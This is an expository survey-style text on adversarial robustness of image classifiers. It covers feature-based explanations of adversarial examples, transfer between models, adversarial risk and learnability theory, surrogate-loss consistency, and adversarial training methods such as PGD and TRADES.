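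The result links the two accounts, but the design almost guarantees it. The attacks had a length of about 0.9 or more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could overwhelm any weak feature. Dropping weak features also raises the loss very little, because the loss is the squared reconstruction error and a weak feature counts 1/900 as much as a strong one. In image classification, by contrast, non-robust features can raise accuracy considerably, so a network that drops them may be less accurate.

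The two accounts still differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, it depends on the data and the perturbation set. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class.

### Transfer between separately trained models

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an input built to fool one model also fools another. An attacker without access to the target's internals can train a surrogate model, attack it with PGD and submit the results to the target. Transfer also helps test the explanations, because it depends on what separately trained models have in common.

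Adversarial examples should transfer between models that rely on the same useful, non-robust features. In the example with 100 weak features, shifting each one by 0.6 against the label defeats any model that relies on their average, whichever sample it was trained on. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction with five architectures. They trained each one on images perturbed using a ResNet-50 and given fixed wrong labels, and measured how well it learned. They also trained each architecture normally and attacked it with examples made for the ResNet-50. The transferred attacks fooled an architecture more often if it had learned more from the perturbed images. Five architectures are a small sample, but Nakkiran's results are consistent with this pattern, since his examples neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful.

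The superposition account makes a finer prediction: the features must also overlap in similar ways. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have the same inner products, so the same attack is best against both. Stevinson and colleagues varied the training data in their artificial task to control how similar the arrangements became:

- When the inputs were independent, the arrangement differed from one random start to the next, and 5% of attacks transferred.
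- When the inputs came in correlated pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred.
- When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

All these networks solved the same kind of task with more than 95% accuracy, so having the same features to represent was not enough for attacks to transfer. Vision transformers trained on the same images from different random starts developed similar overlaps between features, probably because some classes look alike. This fits the common observation that attacks transfer between image classifiers. Li and colleagues found little transfer between networks trained by different methods, such as supervised and contrastive learning. Both accounts are consistent with this result, since the networks may differ in their features or in how those features overlap.

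Neither account explains much about individual cases. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initial weights. One served as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 test images, they made 100 adversarial examples against the surrogate. On average, an example fooled 36% of the targets, and it made 23% of them predict the same wrong class as the surrogate. In a similar MNIST experiment, the figures were 8% and 2%. The rate depended heavily on the original image, and hardly any example fooled every target.

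Katzir and Elovici then made matching examples with a second surrogate. The two surrogates gave the same result, transfer or no transfer, in 80% of cases. Most of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target, and without those examples agreement fell to 27%. An attacker who knows everything except the initial weights therefore cannot reliably predict from a surrogate whether a particular example will transfer.

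These low rates are consistent with shared features, which can make two networks' decision boundaries similar on average while their exact positions near a given image vary by chance. The attack that Katzir and Elovici used stops very close to the surrogate's boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to make the example fail. PGD uses the whole perturbation set, and in Nakkiran's test 52.1% of its examples made a newly trained network predict the intended wrong class.

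Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is a minor threat when a failed attack has serious consequences for the attacker, as it would for someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport. This conclusion does not extend to attackers who can try again. If attempts on different images succeeded independently at the average CIFAR-10 rate of 36%, five attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

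## Adversarial risk and whether minimising it on a sample can work

Ordinary ERM takes no account of attackers. An obvious remedy is to put the attack into the loss, so that each example counts at its worst point in the perturbation set. Write U(x) for the perturbation set of x. The adversarial risk of a model is

R_adv(θ) = E[ the largest value of ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) over all x′ in U(x) ].

Robust ERM chooses the θ that minimises the average of this worst-case loss over the n training pairs. Since U(x) contains x, adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary risk. With the zero-one loss, adversarial risk is the adversarial error, or one minus the robust accuracy.

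For a linear two-class model under an infinity-norm limit, FGSM finds the worst case exactly. In the earlier two-input example, an attacker with ε = 1 lowers the margin from 0.25 to 0.10, which raises the loss from 0.576 to 0.644. For deep networks, trainers have to approximate the worst case with an attack such as PGD.

### Three definitions of an adversarial error

Researchers define an error under attack in different ways. An input x may count as vulnerable if some x′ in U(x) changes the prediction (prediction change), if the prediction at x′ differs from the label given to x (corrupted instance), or if it differs from the true label of x′ (error region). These are the names used by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

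The definitions can give different results even in one dimension. Suppose the true label is "plus" for positive numbers and "minus" for the rest, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.3.

| Classifier and input | The prediction can change | The given label can be missed | The true label can be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier, x = 0.1 | yes | yes | no |
| Always "plus", x = 0.1 | no | no | yes |
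| Always "plus", x = −0.1 | no | yes | yes |

In the first row, the attacker moves 0.1 to −0.2, and the perfect classifier correctly predicts "minus". Adversarial risk counts this as an error because it uses the original input's label. The practical reason is that a training set has labels only for its original inputs. Using the original label does no harm if the perturbation set is small enough that the true label never changes within it. If the set is larger, robust ERM may penalise correct predictions. Counting changed predictions instead requires no labels, but a classifier that ignores its input then counts as perfectly robust.

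### Random corruption, groups and shifted distributions

Robustness to random corruption is a weaker requirement, because it replaces the maximum over U(x) with an average. For example, the linear CIFAR-10 model described earlier was easy to attack, but random changes of the same size barely affected it.

Worst-group risk is the highest average loss among several named groups, measured on unaltered inputs. Suppose night photographs make up a tenth of the data, and a model errs on 30% of them and 2% of the rest. Its average error is 4.8%, but its worst-group error is 30%. A model can perform equally well on every group and still fail on almost every input that an attacker has altered.

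Worst-distribution risk is the highest risk an adversary can cause by replacing the data distribution D with another distribution within some distance of it. Adversarial risk is the special case in which the adversary may move each example by at most ε. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) uses this equivalence in its proofs. Other versions limit only the average movement. With 100 inputs and an average allowance of 1, for example, an adversary could leave 90 alone and move the other ten by 10 each.

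### Does an accurate and robust classifier exist?

Robust ERM produces a robust classifier only if four conditions hold. An accurate and robust classifier has to exist, the sample has to contain enough information to identify it, minimising the loss on the sample has to find it, and a smooth surrogate loss has to be an adequate substitute for the error count.

Some researchers have doubted that such a classifier exists, because of a property of high-dimensional distributions called concentration of measure: any region that holds a modest share of the probability lies close to nearly everything else. Suppose that the inputs of one class follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and that a classifier errs on a share p of them. Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s that

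share of inputs within Euclidean distance ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. If p is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33. An attacker with ε = 2.33 can cause errors on at least half of the inputs, and one with ε = 4.65 on at least 99%. In 3,072 dimensions a typical input has a length of about 55, so a change of 4.65 is fairly small. The inequality holds for every classifier, however the trainer built it.

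The inequality still does not rule out robustness. A classifier that errs on only 1.7 inputs in a million could keep its adversarial error at 1% for ε = 2.33, and the inequality places no limit on one that never errs. The bound is also much weaker under the infinity-norm, because an error region defined by a single coordinate grows by only ε along that coordinate. If pixel values were independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 0.25, a perturbation limit of 8/255 would guarantee only that an error rate of 1% rises to at least 1.4%.

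*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with both concentration and well-separated classes. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier that measures the length of the input separates the classes perfectly and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. But if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, at least half of that sphere lies within about 0.10 of an error.

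In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in the infinity-norm, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of ε = 0.031. If different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is robust. An attack of size ε can move an input at most ε further from the correct class and at most ε closer to another, so the correct class remains the nearest.

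The measurement covers only the images in the collection, and larger collections will probably contain closer pairs. A classifier that compares pixels with stored images also does poorly on new photographs, so we can infer little about how hard it is to learn a robust classifier from the fact that one exists. Still, the measurement is evidence against an inevitable conflict between accuracy and robustness at the usual limits. The two do conflict in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, because noise in the weak features brings the two classes within the attacker's reach. If the classes in photographs are as well separated as they appear, any loss of accuracy from robust training must come from the size of the sample, the model or the training method.

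### How many examples robustness needs

Robust classification can require far more examples than accurate classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two Gaussian classes with opposite means. In a version with 10,000 dimensions, for example, the mean of the positive class is +1 or −1 in each coordinate and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

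With a single training example, each weight is the right value of +1 or −1 plus noise five times as large. Most of the noise cancels out over 10,000 coordinates, and the classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs. But an attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can lower the margin by half the sum of the absolute weights. Noise increases this sum because absolute values don't cancel, so the attacker can lower the margin by about 20,300, while the typical margin is 10,000. Robust accuracy is therefore close to zero. It passes 50% at about five training examples and 99% at ten.

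The gap widens with the dimension. With 100 million dimensions and a noise level of 50, one example is still enough for high clean accuracy, but it takes about 480 for robust accuracy to exceed one half. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues applies to all learning algorithms, not just this averaging rule. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) restates the theorem as showing that, as the dimension d grows, the number of examples needed for ordinary learning stays constant, while the number needed for robust learning grows at least as fast as √d / log d.

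Not all of these extra examples need labels. The classifier learned from one labelled example can label the others with more than 99.9% accuracy, and averaging them then gives much better weights. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this kind in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The Gaussian model is too simple to predict how many photographs a network needs, but it shows that a shortage of data can cause fragility even when a robust classifier exists and clean accuracy is almost perfect.

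### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

A classifier can also need many more parameters to be robust. One measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If L is small, no small perturbation can change the output much. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with p parameters that fit n noisy labels more closely than the noise level would allow a perfect predictor to. For inputs from d-dimensional distributions with enough concentration of measure, they proved that L is at least of the order of

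√(nd / p).

Keeping L at a moderate constant therefore takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, whereas the construction of Zhang and colleagues fits any labels with about 100,000 weights. The requirement may be smaller in practice, since images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions. Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a network is smooth, because the law gives only a lower bound on L.

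The law concerns how well a model fits its training data. Bubeck and Sellke left its connection with robust performance on new data as an open problem, which a preprint by More, Das and colleagues (2026), *Does Order Matter*, addresses for the squared loss. Let v be the variance of the noise in the labels and T the average squared error on the unchanged training inputs. An attack of size ε changes the output by at most Lε, so the average worst-case loss in training is at most (√T + Lε)². On new data no predictor can have an expected squared error below v, with or without an attack. Hence

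robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ v − (√T + Lε)².

With v = 0.25, T = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.04, but the robust test loss is at least 0.25. A smooth function that fits noisy labels therefore looks much more robust on the training set than it is.

More and colleagues then use uniform convergence to turn this gap into a lower bound on L, of the order of n^(1/d). Wu and colleagues (2023) had found the same order without considering attacks. The bound is weak in high dimensions. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is only 1.004. A finer analysis of functions with small robust loss gives a bound that depends on the attack size ε and, for a fixed ε, levels off at a constant divided by ε as the sample grows. The preprint contains no experiments and does not cover cross-entropy, so it establishes the connection in principle but does not show how much it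 matters for image classifiers.

### When every minimiser on the sample can be wrong

For ordinary risk, the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension determines whether ERM can work. A family of classifiers shatters a set of points if its members can give those points every possible combination of labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Straight-line classifiers in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can shatter three points in a triangle but no set of four points. If the VC dimension is finite, there is a sample size at which ERM finds a nearly optimal member of the family, whatever the distribution. If it is infinite, no learner has this guarantee.

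Without attacks, ERM can learn any family of finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues proved that this no longer holds under attack. A proper learner always outputs a member of the family, as ERM and robust ERM do. They showed that there is a family of VC dimension at most 1 for which every proper learner fails at robust classification on some distribution, even though some member of the family has no robust error on that distribution.

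To see why, suppose 3m points all have the label +1 and their perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of m of these points, the family contains one classifier that outputs −1 at one input in the perturbation set of each chosen point and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same input. The family cannot shatter even two inputs, because if one classifier outputs −1 at both, no other classifier outputs −1 at either.

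Suppose the data distribution is uniform over 2m of the points, chosen at random. The classifier whose secret inputs lie near the other m points is perfectly robust for this distribution. But the learner sees only m examples, and every member of the family labels all of them correctly. It can rule out the classifiers with secret inputs near the training points, but it cannot tell which of the unseen points are in use, and at least half of them are. On average, at least m/2 of the chosen classifier's secret inputs therefore lie near points in use, which gives an average robust error of at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. Since the robust error cannot exceed 1, it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

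A larger sample is enough for this family, so Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such families, one for each m. Each classifier also outputs −1 on the points that belong to every other m, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier built for a different m. The combined family still has VC dimension at most 1, but no sample size is enough for it.

### A majority vote can succeed

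An improper learner may output a classifier from outside the family, which solves the problem here. Among any three classifiers built for the same m, at most one is wrong at any secret input, so their majority vote is right however the attacker changes the input. No member of the family matches this vote, because each member is wrong at some secret inputs.

The general algorithm of Montasser and colleagues works for every family of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. If some member of the family has no robust error, it goes as follows:

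1. Take every subset of k training examples, where k is a fixed multiple of the VC dimension. Run robust ERM on each subset and pool the resulting classifiers.
2. Replace each training input with all its perturbed versions. Treat versions as identical if every classifier in the pool has the same success or failure on them, which leaves a finite list.
3. Apply boosting, a method that repeatedly adds a classifier and gives more weight to the inputs that earlier ones got wrong. For any weighting of the list, some classifier in the pool has a weighted error below 1/3, so boosting can continue until at least five ninths of the chosen classifiers are right on every item.
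4. Output the majority vote of a small selection of these classifiers.

The vote makes no errors on any perturbed training input. It also does well on new data, because a small number of training examples determines it completely, which limits overfitting. The number of examples required can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, though it grows much more slowly for linear classifiers.

Nobody could run this algorithm at a realistic scale, because 50,000 examples and subsets of ten would give a pool of more than 10⁴⁰ classifiers. The negative result is also a worst case, which relies on a family of classifiers whose weak spots no training example can reveal. Nothing in the proof suggests that neural networks behave this way. Robust ERM does work if the classifiers' worst-case zero-one losses form a family of finite VC dimension.

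Robust learning can also be possible when the VC dimension is infinite. If an attacker may replace any input with any other, only a constant answer can be robust. When one of the two constant answers is always right, a single training example is enough to identify it, even if the family contains every possible classifier and has infinite VC dimension. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) concludes that robust learning has to go beyond ERM and uniform convergence. The theorem supports this conclusion for guarantees that hold for every family, but it does not show that robust ERM fails on the problems people care about.

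### Why convex surrogates can fail under attack

Trainers minimise a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, so they also need to know that a low surrogate risk leads to a low error. A loss is consistent if any sequence of models that approaches the lowest possible surrogate risk also approaches the lowest possible error. Cross-entropy and many other convex losses are consistent when there is no attacker. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution when there is an attacker.

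Frank and Niles-Weed give a short version of the proof. In their example, the positive and negative examples have the same uniform distribution over a small ball, so the two labels are equally likely at every input. The attacker can move any input in the ball to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no classifier can do better.

Suppose a model's score is 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves a positive example away from the centre, to a point where the score is negative, and moves a negative example to the centre, where the score is positive. Every example becomes an error with a margin of −1/n, so the adversarial error is 1. The surrogate risk, here the cross-entropy, is log(1 + exp(1/n)), which is 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.6936 for n = 1,000. As n grows, it approaches log 2 = 0.6931, the lowest value any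 model can reach here, while the adversarial error stays at 1. Monitoring only the surrogate risk during training would therefore not reveal the failure.

If the loss φ(m) is a convex function of the margin m, the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is at least φ(0), so no score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero on inputs whose labels are evenly mixed. For large n, scores of 1/n and −1/n have nearly the same loss as a score of zero, but the change of sign between them gives an attacker a way to cause errors. Without an attacker, the change of sign would not raise the error rate, because either answer at such an input is wrong half the time.

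The remedy is a loss that makes scores near zero expensive. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that, for the usual kind of decreasing surrogate, a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when some s satisfies

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0).

Meunier and colleagues had proposed a shifted sigmoid, φ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(m − τ)) with τ > 0, which meets this condition. With τ = 1 and evenly mixed labels, the average loss is 0.731 at a score of zero and about 0.5 at a very large score of either sign. The ordinary sigmoid, with τ = 0, fails because its average loss is 0.5 at every score. But losses that meet the condition are not convex, and the shifted sigmoid is almost flat at large negative margins, so badly misclassified examples contribute little to gradient descent.

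### How often this happens

The counterexample is extreme because its ball lets the attacker erase every difference between the classes. Meunier and colleagues showed that ordinary surrogates remain consistent under attack if some classifier has no adversarial error. With two classes, every error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 (about 0.693), so the adversarial error is at most the adversarial cross-entropy risk divided by log 2, and it approaches zero if that risk does. The separation between CIFAR-10 classes therefore suggests that cross-entropy is a sound surrogate at the usual attack limit, provided that the separation extends to new images.

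Between these two extremes, consistency depends on the distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for distributions with a probability density, an ordinary convex surrogate is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is essentially unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same if any classifier that matches them wherever they agree is also optimal.

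For two equally common Gaussian classes on a line, with means of −1 and 1 and the same variance, the best classifier is essentially unique if ε is less than 1, half the distance between the means, and cross-entropy is then consistent. If the variance is 1 and ε is 1.5, a threshold at zero has an adversarial error of 69%, while always answering "plus" or always answering "minus" has an error of 50%. The best classifier is then no longer essentially unique, and cross-entropy is no longer consistent. If the Gaussians instead share a mean and differ in variance, the best classifier is essentially unique for every ε.

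*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) calls failures of consistency "rather atypical". It bounds how fast the adversarial error falls as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, including for convex losses on distributions where they are consistent. But the examples with known answers are mostly one-dimensional, and at least one distribution has no essentially unique best classifier at any ε above zero. Nobody yet has a general test for high-dimensional data such as images. The theory also assumes that the learner can choose any function, while in practice the choice is limited to networks of one architecture.

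### An attacker can maximise the wrong quantity

With more than two classes, cross-entropy causes a separate problem inside the maximum. The attacker looks for the changed input with the highest loss, but this may not be an input that the model gets wrong. Suppose that two changed versions of an image produce the following probabilities:

| Changed version | True class | Other classes | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
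|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 and 0.33 | correct | 1.08 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 and 0 | wrong | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose an input that the model classifies correctly and miss one that it misclassifies. With k classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of almost log k, or 2.30 for ten classes, while a wrong one can have a loss as low as 0.693. This cannot happen with two classes, where the loss depends only on the margin.

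Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue from examples like this that training against such an attacker carries no guarantee of robustness. That claim is too strong if the attacker finds the maximum loss. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so an average worst-case loss of 0.07 would limit the share of vulnerable inputs to about 10%. At an average of 0.693 or more, every input could be vulnerable. In practice PGD finds only local maxima, so the measured worst-case loss may be lower than the true one.

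### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robust ERM is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues propose giving the two players different objectives. The defender needs a smooth upper bound on the error, and cross-entropy provides one. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises

(score of class j) − (score of the true class)

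over the perturbation set, then chooses the class for which the result is largest. A positive result means that the changed input is an error. If the largest possible result is zero or below, the attacker cannot make any wrong class overtake the true one. In the table above, the attacker would choose B, because the best wrong class leads by log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 there and trails by 0.03 at A. The defender then takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy at the chosen input.

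This attacker's objective matches the error count exactly, and gradient methods can work with it, but its maximum is still hard to find when the model is a deep network. The method also takes more computation because it runs one attack for each wrong class, which means nine per image on CIFAR-10.

When used to test existing models, the new attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine of the leading CIFAR-10 defences of the time. Auto-PGD targeting each class in turn did almost exactly as well, so evaluators already had a good substitute for maximising cross-entropy.

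Any advantage would therefore have to come from training. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against each kind of attacker and tested them with ten steps of PGD. Networks trained against the usual attacker fell from 46.7% robust accuracy at their best point to 39.9% at the end of training, an example of robust overfitting. Networks trained with separate objectives fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%, so the new method avoided the decline but did not raise the best result. The size of the decline is uncertain, because the final ordinary network scored higher, at 42.6%, under Auto-PGD, which should be the stronger attack.

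## Adversarial training and its results

Adversarial training approximates robust ERM by replacing the worst input in each perturbation set with the worst one an attack can find. Training against a weak attack can therefore produce a network that resists only that attack.

### Attack first, then update

Mądry and colleagues use PGD as the attack. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training pairs.
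2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every input in the batch, which gives an attacked input in each perturbation set.
3. Hold the attacked inputs fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels.
4. Subtract η times this gradient from the weights, and return to step 1 with a new batch.

The trainer has to repeat the attack each time, because a perturbation that fools the current weights may fail after an update.

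The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass per update, while adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs eight. Recent work usually uses ten steps, which requires eleven passes. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a network of 302 million weights for 10,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. If an epoch means 50,000 images, that is about 488,000 updates. At their reported speed, the run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

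### When the gradient at the worst input is correct

Step 3 ignores something. A change in the weights can also change which input is worst, but the gradient treats the attacked input as fixed. Danskin's theorem gives the conditions under which this is correct. For one training pair, let Ψ(θ) be the largest value of ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) over all x′ in U(x). Suppose that U(x) is closed and bounded, that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is continuous, and that only one input x* attains the maximum. Then

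∇Ψ(θ) = ∇ℓ(f(x*; θ), y), with x* held fixed.

A small change in the weights may shift the worst input slightly away from x*. But x* was already the attacker's best choice, so the shift adds only a higher-order term to the loss.

The earlier linear example, with weights (0.1, 0.05), input (2, 1), label +1 and ε = 1, confirms the formula. The worst input is (1, 0), where the margin is 0.10 and the gradient is −(1, 0)/(1 + exp(0.10)) = (−0.475, 0). In this model the worst-case loss has an explicit form,

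log(1 + exp(−(2w₁ + w₂ − |w₁| − |w₂|))),

and differentiating it gives the same result. A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.148, 0.05) and increases the infinity-norm distance to the boundary from 1.67 to 1.75, whereas an ordinary training step left it unchanged. Adversarial training puts no more weight on the second coordinate because the attacker can reduce it to zero.

The worst-case loss may have no gradient when several inputs are equally bad for the model. If w₂ is 0, the attacker gains nothing by changing the second coordinate, so every value from 0 to 2 is equally bad. The gradients at these inputs differ, and Ψ has a kink because lowering w₂ raises the worst-case loss while raising w₂ leaves it unchanged. If the attack returned (1, 2), the update would raise w₂ for no benefit. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, gives the same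 condition for models that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient exists if all the worst inputs give the same gradient, and the formula fails when all the weights are zero. Sabelli also shows that adversarial training can be harder to control. A small enough constant step size brings SGD steadily closer to the best weights in ordinary least squares without noise, but no constant step size guarantees this in the adversarial version with data from one Gaussian class.

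PGD may return only a local maximum, and then the theorem no longer applies to the true worst case. A gradient step computed at such a point still lowers the loss there, but it may not lower the loss at a worse input elsewhere in the set. More seriously, training can reduce the loss either by making the network robust or by making the attack miss high-loss inputs that still exist.

### TRADES: separating ordinary errors from boundary errors

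Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changed the objective rather than the attack. Their method, TRADES, starts from an exact split. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and let f(x) be the score. If an attacker can cause an error on x, either the network already misclassifies x, or it classifies x correctly and the sign of the score changes somewhere in U(x). These cases cannot overlap, so

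robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues under twenty steps of PGD, the split is 54.2% = 12.7% + 41.5%.

Neither error has a useful gradient, so each needs a surrogate. Let φ be a decreasing loss that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or below, such as cross-entropy with logarithms to base 2. The average of φ(y·f(x)) is then an upper bound on the ordinary error. A boundary error requires an x′ in U(x) at which f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. Dividing this product by a positive number λ doesn't change its sign, so the average of the largest value of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is an upper bound on the boundary error. Adding the two bounds gives an objective to minimise:

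average of [ φ(y·f(x)) + the largest value of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over x′ in U(x) ].

With more than two classes, TRADES replaces the product of scores with a comparison of probabilities. Let p be the network's probabilities at x and q its probabilities at x′. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the sum of pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) over the classes, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The loss on one pair becomes

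cross-entropy at x + β × the largest KL(p‖q) over x′ in U(x),

where β plays the part of 1/λ. Suppose there are two classes, the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers this to 0.6. The cross-entropy at x is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so with β = 3 the loss is 0.784. The multi-class version borrows the idea of the two-class bound but does not inherit its proof.

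The divergence does not involve the label, so it penalises a change of prediction even where the original prediction is wrong. A network that gave the same output for every input would reduce it to zero. Only the cross-entropy term favours correct predictions, so β sets the balance between accuracy and stability. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 71.2% to 71.3%, at β = 3, and then fell to 70.7%, so beyond that point the loss of clean accuracy brought no gain in robustness.

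### Catastrophic overfitting under single-step attacks

Replacing PGD with FGSM reduces the number of passes per update from eight or more to two, but makes it much easier for training to produce weights that resist the attack without being robust. Suppose a network has a margin of 1 on an image. As every colour value moves in the FGSM direction, the margin falls steadily to −1 at a change of 4/255 and climbs back to 1 at 8/255. FGSM with ε = 8/255 jumps to the far end, where the loss is 0.313, the same as on the clean image, so single-step training does not penalise weights that produce this shape. PGD with steps of 2/255 finds the midpoint, where the loss is 1.313 and the prediction is wrong.

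Real networks can reach such a state suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within a short period of training, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) trained a network with a randomly started FGSM attack at ε = 16/255, and it collapsed in the ninth epoch. Lin links the onset to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which lower the loss that the attack is meant to raise. Training on these examples distorted the decision boundary further and produced more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that they help cause it. Lin also found that collapsed networks depend on shortcuts in their weights that defeat only the single-step attack, and that perturbing the weights during training disrupts these shortcuts.

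Other remedies start the attack from a random point, add more noise, vary the step size, or penalise differences between the input gradient at an image and at a nearby point. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, change the training loss instead. Let Δ be the change that the attack causes in the vector of class scores, p the probabilities on the clean input, and e a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Because the curvature of cross-entropy in the scores is at most ½,

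loss at x′ ≤ loss at x + Δ·(p − e) + ¼‖Δ‖².

If an attack moves two scores from (1, 0) to (0, 0), for example, the loss rises to 0.693 and the bound is 0.832. Minimising the bound penalises large changes in the scores, and You and Lee report that it makes existing single-step methods more robust. The basic weakness remains because the only perturbed input the bound uses is the one the attack returns. In the example where the margin falls and recovers, Δ is zero at the FGSM input, so the bound doesn't reflect the dip.

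### Robust overfitting under stronger attacks

Training with PGD largely avoids this collapse, but the network can still overfit more slowly. Test accuracy often peaks and then declines, even while the adversarial loss on the training images keeps falling. In ordinary training, by comparison, test accuracy usually holds up long after the network has fitted the training set. Rice and colleagues drew attention to this decline, known as robust overfitting, in 2020.

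Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% in epoch 108 and fell 5.3 points to 42.5% by the end of training. Accuracy declined little at ε = 2/255. The drop was also smaller at higher limits, 4.6 points at 12/255 and 3.2 points at 16/255, but accuracy peaked at only 38.7% and 31.3% there.

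A trainer can avoid most of the decline by testing the network on held-out images during training and keeping the best version. However, this does not explain why the decline happens, and it gives up any benefit from further training.

### Shared features or unlearnable images?

Wei and colleagues argue that robust overfitting happens because the network loses cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels, for example, distinguish cars and trucks from the eight other CIFAR-10 classes. But wheels also raise the score for "truck" on an image of a car, and the loss penalises this because the label puts all the probability on "car". Early in training, the benefit of ruling out the other eight classes outweighs the penalty. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features specific to cars and memorising individual images.

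To measure the change, Wei and colleagues listed how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to a class's score, averaged over attacked test images of that class. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. The total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the peak, then fell to 9.0 by the end. In a separate run with single-step attacks, it fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. When they used a second network's predictions to soften the labels, the total and the robust accuracy both stayed nearly level.

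This evidence shows that shared features and robustness decline together, but not that losing the features causes robustness to decline. Wei and colleagues support the causal claim with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other classes. They prove that adversarial training gives the shared features no weight once the attack exceeds some size, even though using them always makes the true class more likely to outscore any given other class.

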